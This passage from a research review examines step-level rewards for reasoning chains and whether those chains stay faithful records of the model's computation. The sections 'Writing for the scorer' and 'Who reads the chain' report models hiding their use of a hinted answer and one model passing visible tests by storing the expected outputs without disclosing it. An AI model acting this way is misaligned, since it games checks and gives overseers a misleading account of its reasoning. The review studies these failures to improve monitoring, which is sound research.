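| Reward shaping, Qwen-0.6B | 40.7% | 36.3% | 5,890 | 1,806 |
| Reward shaping, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 59.6% | 55.9% | 4,741 | 1,993 |
| Reward shaping, Qwen-4B | 62.4% | 62.3% | 6,132 | 2,026 |
| Reward shaping, Phi-Reasoning-4B | 59.6% | 62.6% | 5,515 | 2,992 |
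| Reward shaping, Qwen-8B | 61.9% | 68.3% | 6,252 | 2,313 |

Both methods removed at least 45% of the tokens, so much of the original text was unnecessary for these problems. The accuracy gains are harder to interpret because the SWAP models received extra training on mathematics, which may have improved them regardless of the length penalty. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a competing method called Laser-D reached almost the same accuracy, 66.7%, with 4,573 tokens.

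Zeng and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens. Before training, Qwen-8B averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME problems, so many of its chains probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. In that case, shorter chains would raise accuracy even if the reasoning were no better. The two smallest models lost about four points each.

A token's probability measures how predictable it was, which can differ from how much it contributed. For example, a number copied from the question is highly predictable and may add nothing, while a remark that exposes a mistake may be unexpected.

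### Whether the chain keeps to its task

None of these training experiments directly tests whether token rewards keep a long chain on task. They measure final accuracy, step correctness or length, and a model can improve on all three without becoming less likely to stray from the task.

Some of their components come close. The alignment score in ReasonFlux-PRM penalises steps that have little to do with the final response. But if a chain drifts to a different question and the response answers that question, the steps will still align with the response. DeltaBench's annotators marked 27% of the reasoning as not useful, and the same measure could be used to compare models before and after training. *LogicTrack* (2026) scores each step on whether it rests on the given premises and whether a logic solver confirms that it follows. A step that calculates what the shirt customer saved would pass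 both checks, although the problem asks what the customer pays.

A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same problems, with the same total reward for each response. One copy would receive the reward token by token and another only at the end, so any difference would come from when the reward is given. Annotators who didn't know which copy wrote a chain would mark each section as working on the question, exploring a relevant alternative or pursuing something else. They would also check whether the final answer addressed the question. To test whether models can learn from preferences to keep their reasoning relevant to the question, the token rewards would have to be estimated from preference labels. A second comparison would use outcome labels.

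The test should measure both how often a chain leaves the task and how quickly it returns, because models with the same share of off-task text can have detours of very different lengths. As with errors and repairs, a model that leaves the task at 1% of steps and returns with a 20% chance at each step spends the same share of a long chain off task as one that leaves at 0.1% of steps and returns with a 2% chance. The first model's detours last 5 steps on average, while the second's last 50 and could use up the space it needs to finish. Researchers could measure the return rate by inserting the same irrelevant calculation into each model's unfinished chains and counting the tokens until the model resumes the original problem.

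## Whether rewarded chains stay an honest record

Every step in a chain can be correct and on task even if the chain doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an honest chain "faithful", but they also use the word for other properties. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) distinguish context faithfulness, where the source material supports each step, from process faithfulness, where the text reflects the computation behind the answer. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) also discuss logical faithfulness, where the stated steps entail the answer.

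These properties come apart in the shirt problem if the prompt includes a note with the figure 33.

| What the model does | Context supports every step | Steps entail the answer | Text reflects the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates 33 and writes out the working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies 33 from the note, then writes the same working | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adds a tax of 4, answers 34 and writes out that working | No | Yes | Yes |
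| Writes out the discount, then copies 33 without saying so | Yes | No | No |

The first two chains contain the same words, so neither a scorer nor a human judge can tell them apart using only the text, however many comparisons people make. Detecting the copied answer requires testing the model itself, for example by changing the note to 35 and seeing whether the answer becomes 35 while the working still comes to 33.

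### Rewarding steps that the source supports

The favourable evidence mostly concerns context faithfulness. Pham and colleagues collected 160,000 chains from ten models answering questions about supplied passages, and had people annotate every step in 437 of them. Among the annotated chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% reached the right answer. The researchers picked chains that language-model judges disagreed about, so the share could differ in ordinary use.

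They then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO. One version of the reward depended only on the answer. The other added a score from a process reward model trained to recognise unsupported steps. The table gives the faithfulness score, averaged over the steps of each chain, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge.

| Model size | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
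| 1.7 billion | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

A second judge, from Google's Gemma family, agreed on the direction of every change. Adding the step reward also improved answers on both kinds of question, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Only the smallest model showed large effects, and at 4 billion parameters the answer reward alone did no harm.

The judges were not fully independent of the training. The process reward model learned what counts as unsupported from labels agreed on by three models, including Qwen3.5-27B and a Gemma model. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect those judges' biases.

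Two other 2026 methods are called FaithRL. The one in Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trains small reasoning models to answer questions about a given text. A hallucination detector scores each sentence of the chain +1 if the text supports it and −1 if it doesn't. When the final answer is right, each token receives its sentence's score, minus any penalties for repetition. When the final answer is wrong, every token receives −1.

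The method also cuts a chain at its first unsupported sentence and has the model continue again from there. If the original attempt gets a reward of −1 and the new one gets +1, the rewards average zero over the shared opening, so only the text after the cut is favored or penalized. Similarly, when the two chains in a preference pair share a beginning, the label focuses on the text where they differ.

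On questions about news articles, this training reduced the share of unsupported sentences in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's chains from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was right and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong. This result is more convincing because the judge was a different model from the detector used in training. GRPO with answer rewards alone made the answers more faithful to the articles but the chains less faithful.

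Nie and colleagues also tested whether unsupported sentences matter when the answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on such sentences, and the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of them. That figure overstates the typical rate, because they generated five questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors.

The sentence rewards may have contributed less than the new continuations. The share of answers that the text supported averaged 66.2% across five datasets before training and 79.8% with the full method. Without the continuations, it reached only 67.2%, compared with 77.3% for ordinary GRPO, although accuracy still rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. These figures cover only the answers, so they don't show how the chains would have changed.

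The other method comes from Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, subtitled *Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization*. It uses datasets that list the documents needed to answer each question. A verifier checks whether each step relies only on those documents, so a true but irrelevant step can fail. Let $v_t$ be 1 if token $t$ belongs to a step that passes and 0 otherwise. In the setting that worked best, GRPO's update for that token is multiplied by

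$$m_t = \begin{cases} v_t & \text{if the response has a positive advantage,}\\ 1-v_t & \text{if its advantage is zero or negative.}\end{cases}$$

Supported steps get all the credit for a good response, and unsupported steps take all the blame for a bad one.

The reward for the final answer also discourages guessing. If the model answers correctly at rate $x_0$ and wrongly at rate $y_0$ before training, the reward is $y_0$ for a correct answer, $-x_0$ for a wrong one, and zero for declining an answerable question. For a Qwen model that initially answered 59.2% of questions correctly and 16.3% wrongly, answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds $0.592/(0.592+0.163)\approx 78\%$.

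During training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while GRPO and another outcome-based method produced no meaningful improvement. Some rise is unsurprising, since the method rewards this share. Gui and colleagues found a smaller gain on GSM8K, which was not in the training data. In correctly answered problems, 68.3% of the steps were faithful, compared with 52.3% with GRPO. Their judge compared steps with a reference solution, so it may have marked down valid alternative approaches.

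The new answer reward did more than the step weighting to reduce wrong answers. Averaged over three question-answering datasets, the Qwen model trained with GRPO was wrong 14.4% of the time. The answer reward alone lowered this to 8.8%, the step weighting alone to 12.0%, and the two together to 7.3%. Accuracy with both was 82.4%, almost the same as GRPO's 82.8%, so the drop in wrong answers came from the model declining more questions.

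GRACE and both versions of FaithRL base their step rewards on explicit judgements of whether the source supports each step. Their results are therefore evidence for step-level supervision, but they give no evidence that scores inferred from pairwise preferences would have the same effect. They also don't test process faithfulness, since a model that copied 33 from the note and wrote out a sound calculation would pass all three checks.

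### Writing for the scorer

Rewarding the text of a chain gives the model a reason to write what the scorer likes, whether or not it is true. Suppose the model has copied the answer from the note. It can present only the calculation, which the scorer rates 0.9, or also mention the note, which the scorer rates 0.5 because the remark looks like a lapse in reasoning. Both versions give the right answer. Under the usual objective with a drift penalty of $b = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of leaving out the note by

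$$e^{(0.9-0.5)/0.1} \approx 55.$$

A model that originally mentioned the note half the time would then mention it less than 2% of the time, while copying from it as often as before.

If the scorer's preference were reversed so that mentioning the note earned the higher score, the model would mention it more than 98% of the time, even when it had worked out the answer on its own, and a reader could learn almost nothing from the mention. A mention is informative only if it appears more often when the note affected the answer than when it didn't, and a scorer given only the text can't check whether the note had any effect.

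Nie and colleagues encountered a mild form of the problem. Their detector rewarded supported sentences, so the model learned to write sentences that were correct but added nothing. They added a penalty for repeatedly returning to the same earlier sentence. Removing it lowered average accuracy modestly, from 62.3% to 61.1%. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues reported that training pressure on chains can make them less informative to overseers.

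One remedy is to reward a chain for what it reveals about the model's behaviour. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes a method by Hase and Potts, counterfactual simulation training, that rewards a chain for helping a second model predict how the first would respond to a changed input. In the shirt example, a chain that mentioned the note would help the second model predict that changing the note to 35 changes the answer, and a chain that hid the note would mislead it. One could turn these predictions into preference labels by preferring the more helpful of two chains, but the labels would measure something that a person comparing two responses normally can't see.

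### Who reads the chain

The pressure on a chain depends on what the labeller judges and what the scorer reads. It is most direct when the labeller reads the chain. The labels then reflect the labeller's opinion of the reasoning, which can help when the labeller recognises unsupported steps, as in GRACE. But a person who prefers confident, orderly explanations will bring that preference into the labels too. Preferences between complete chains are especially ambiguous, because the label doesn't show whether the judge preferred the reasoning, the answer or the style.

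The labeller may instead check only the answer while a learned scorer evaluates the chain, as in PRIME and IPVRM. The labels then don't favor pleasing text, but the scorer can still reward wording that tends to accompany right answers. Suppose chains containing "I'm not sure about the tax" are right half the time and the others 80% of the time. A scorer trained on those results will learn to give chains with the phrase a lower estimate. If that estimate is the policy's reward, the policy can raise it by dropping the phrase while remaining just as unsure. Log-ratio rewards had already picked up surface features such as line breaks. The PRIME and IPVRM results measure accuracy and error detection, so they don't show how much this kind of training changes a chain's honesty.

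GRPO with answer checks shares a final reward among the tokens without evaluating the chain. DeepSeek-R1's preference-based helpfulness reward also scored only the final summary, not the chain. PPO is a borderline case because its critic uses the chain to predict the reward, but an accurate critic only reduces noise and doesn't add reward for particular wording.

When training scores only the final result, the model has no incentive to write a chain that pleases a scorer, but it also has no incentive to write a complete one. Jia and colleagues trained models this way. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model solved arithmetic problems whose prompts contained a suggested answer, which was right 75% of the time. As training continued, the model followed wrong suggestions more often, but its chains seldom mentioned them.

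In another experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model repaired faulty programs and earned its reward by passing tests it could see. It soon passed nearly all of them but only about 32% of the hidden tests, because many of its programs simply stored the expected outputs. The model almost never disclosed this in its chains. Keeping scorers away from the chain therefore removes one source of pressure but does not make the chain an honest record.

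Existing reasoning models also vary widely in how much they disclose. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. The test counts only cases where the hint changed the model's answer, so it measures one aspect of process faithfulness. The rate at which chains acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among hint types, the rate was lowest for appeals to consistency, at 35.5%.

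These rates depend considerably on how acknowledgements are counted. In an earlier analysis of the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on the text examined, since a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. Young interprets this as suppression, although a short response would leave out much of the trace anyway. The models differ in their data, design and training, so the comparison can't show whether a particular kind of reward made one model more candid than another.

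### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues try to make chains more transparent without scoring them. They treat faithfulness as a question of how information travels from the prompt $P$ through the chain $C$ to the answer $A$, and set three conditions:

- The chain is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy $H(A\mid C)$ is low.
- It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing once the chain is known, so the mutual information $I(P;A\mid C)$ is close to zero.
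- It is necessary if changing the chain changes the answer.

Suppose a chain calculates 33, but the model copies its answer of 33 from the note. The chain can still be sufficient, since a reader could get the answer from it. It fails the other two conditions if changing the note would change the answer but changing the calculation would not.

The method keeps the usual rewards and sampled responses but changes how GRPO updates the policy. The researchers tested four versions. The first stops answer tokens from drawing on the prompt directly during the update, so information from the prompt has to reach them through the chain. The second leaves the model's calculations unchanged and blocks only the training signal along that direct route. The third, CoT Gradient, lets only chain positions contribute directly to weight changes. The fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the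 prompt to make the answer depend less on the prompt.

In the arithmetic experiment, all four altered updates made the model mention the suggested answer much more often. CoT Gradient also produced considerably more correct answers when the suggestion was wrong. To test whether the value mentioned in the chain affected the model's answers, the researchers changed the suggested value in either the prompt or the chain and measured how far the answer probabilities moved. Changing it in the prompt had the larger effect after ordinary training, but changing it in the chain had at least as large an effect after most of the altered updates.

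The results for program repair were less complete. Three of the four versions made chains much more likely to reveal that the program stored the expected outputs, but the fourth, which blocked only the training signal, did not. None stopped the model from writing such programs. Someone monitoring the chain would be more likely to notice the behaviour, but would still have to act on it.

The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to situations not seen in training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without hints, then inserted wrong hints at test time. Models trained with ordinary GRPO and with CoT Gradient had similar accuracy without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. With ordinary GRPO, the chains that followed a hint became less likely to mention it as training went on. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of them still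 contained the hint's value at the end of training. This is a loose standard, because a chain can contain the value without saying where it came from, but explicit acknowledgements also held steady.

In this experiment, the researchers could not use the two versions that block the direct route, because the computing resources they need grow with the square of the text's length. That would be a serious obstacle for chains of tens of thousands of tokens, but CoT Gradient avoids it.

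Jia and colleagues' general-purpose measures need more validation. The main ones compare the answer's sensitivity to prompt tokens with its sensitivity to chain tokens. They were checked on two models, one of which acknowledged influential hints 89.4% of the time and the other 54.3%. The entropy and sensitivity measures ranked the two correctly, but a measure based on removing the chain reversed the order. With only two models, an irrelevant measure would rank them correctly half the time. The sensitivity measures also add up over tokens, so a longer chain may look more necessary just because it has more tokens.

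### Stopping once the answer is ready

Parekh and Goyal measure something different again, which they call temporal faithfulness. They ask whether a model keeps writing apparent deliberation after its answer is already available. To find out, they interrupt a chain after each step and make the model answer at once. If the first correct answer comes after step $c$ of a chain with $T$ steps, the share of later steps is

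$$\frac{T-c}{\max(T-1,1)}.$$

If a six-step solution to the shirt problem could already yield 33 after step 3, it would score $3/5 = 0.6$. A chain that never yields the right answer scores zero by convention.

Their method, ProFIL, trains a small classifier, or probe, to recognise these later steps from a language model's internal activity. During GRPO, a frozen copy of the original model processes each new chain and the frozen probe scores it. Chains with a high average score get no reward and have no direct influence on the update. The probe's labels come from checked answers, so it scores chains whose quality no one has judged.

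The table shows the share of output that the probe flagged and the final model's accuracy, after ordinary GRPO and after ProFIL.

| Task | Flagged, GRPO | Flagged, ProFIL | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

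The problem seems to disappear on GSM8K, but that is a change of only three chains out of 500. LiveCodeBench provides the strongest evidence, because a GPT-4.1 judge that never saw the probe's scores also rated more chains as faithful, 73% against 49%. A length penalty shortened the chains but raised the flagged share to 37.4%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the result. Parekh and Goyal also labelled new chains by forced answering and found that the frozen probe still separated the two kinds perfectly, which is evidence that the policy hadn't learned to evade it. Each condition had only one training run.

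They report that on LiveCodeBench, chains with high probe scores were right about 33% of the time, compared with 9% for chains with low scores. They call the extra text a "confidence ritual". A simpler explanation comes from the labels. A chain can contain steps after the first correct answer only if it reaches a correct answer, so a probe trained on those labels should give higher scores to successful chains.

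Forced answering also treats checking as padding. If a model correctly writes 33 and then recalculates the tax, the recalculation counts against the chain. If the model had written 34, the same habit could have caught the mistake. Parekh and Goyal point out that their definition protects actual corrections, because the first correct answer comes only after the error is fixed. But the model doesn't know in advance which checks will find an error, so penalising the ones that don't could also discourage the ones that would. The lower final accuracy on LiveCodeBench would fit that explanation, although a 3-point difference on 131 problems is within sampling error.
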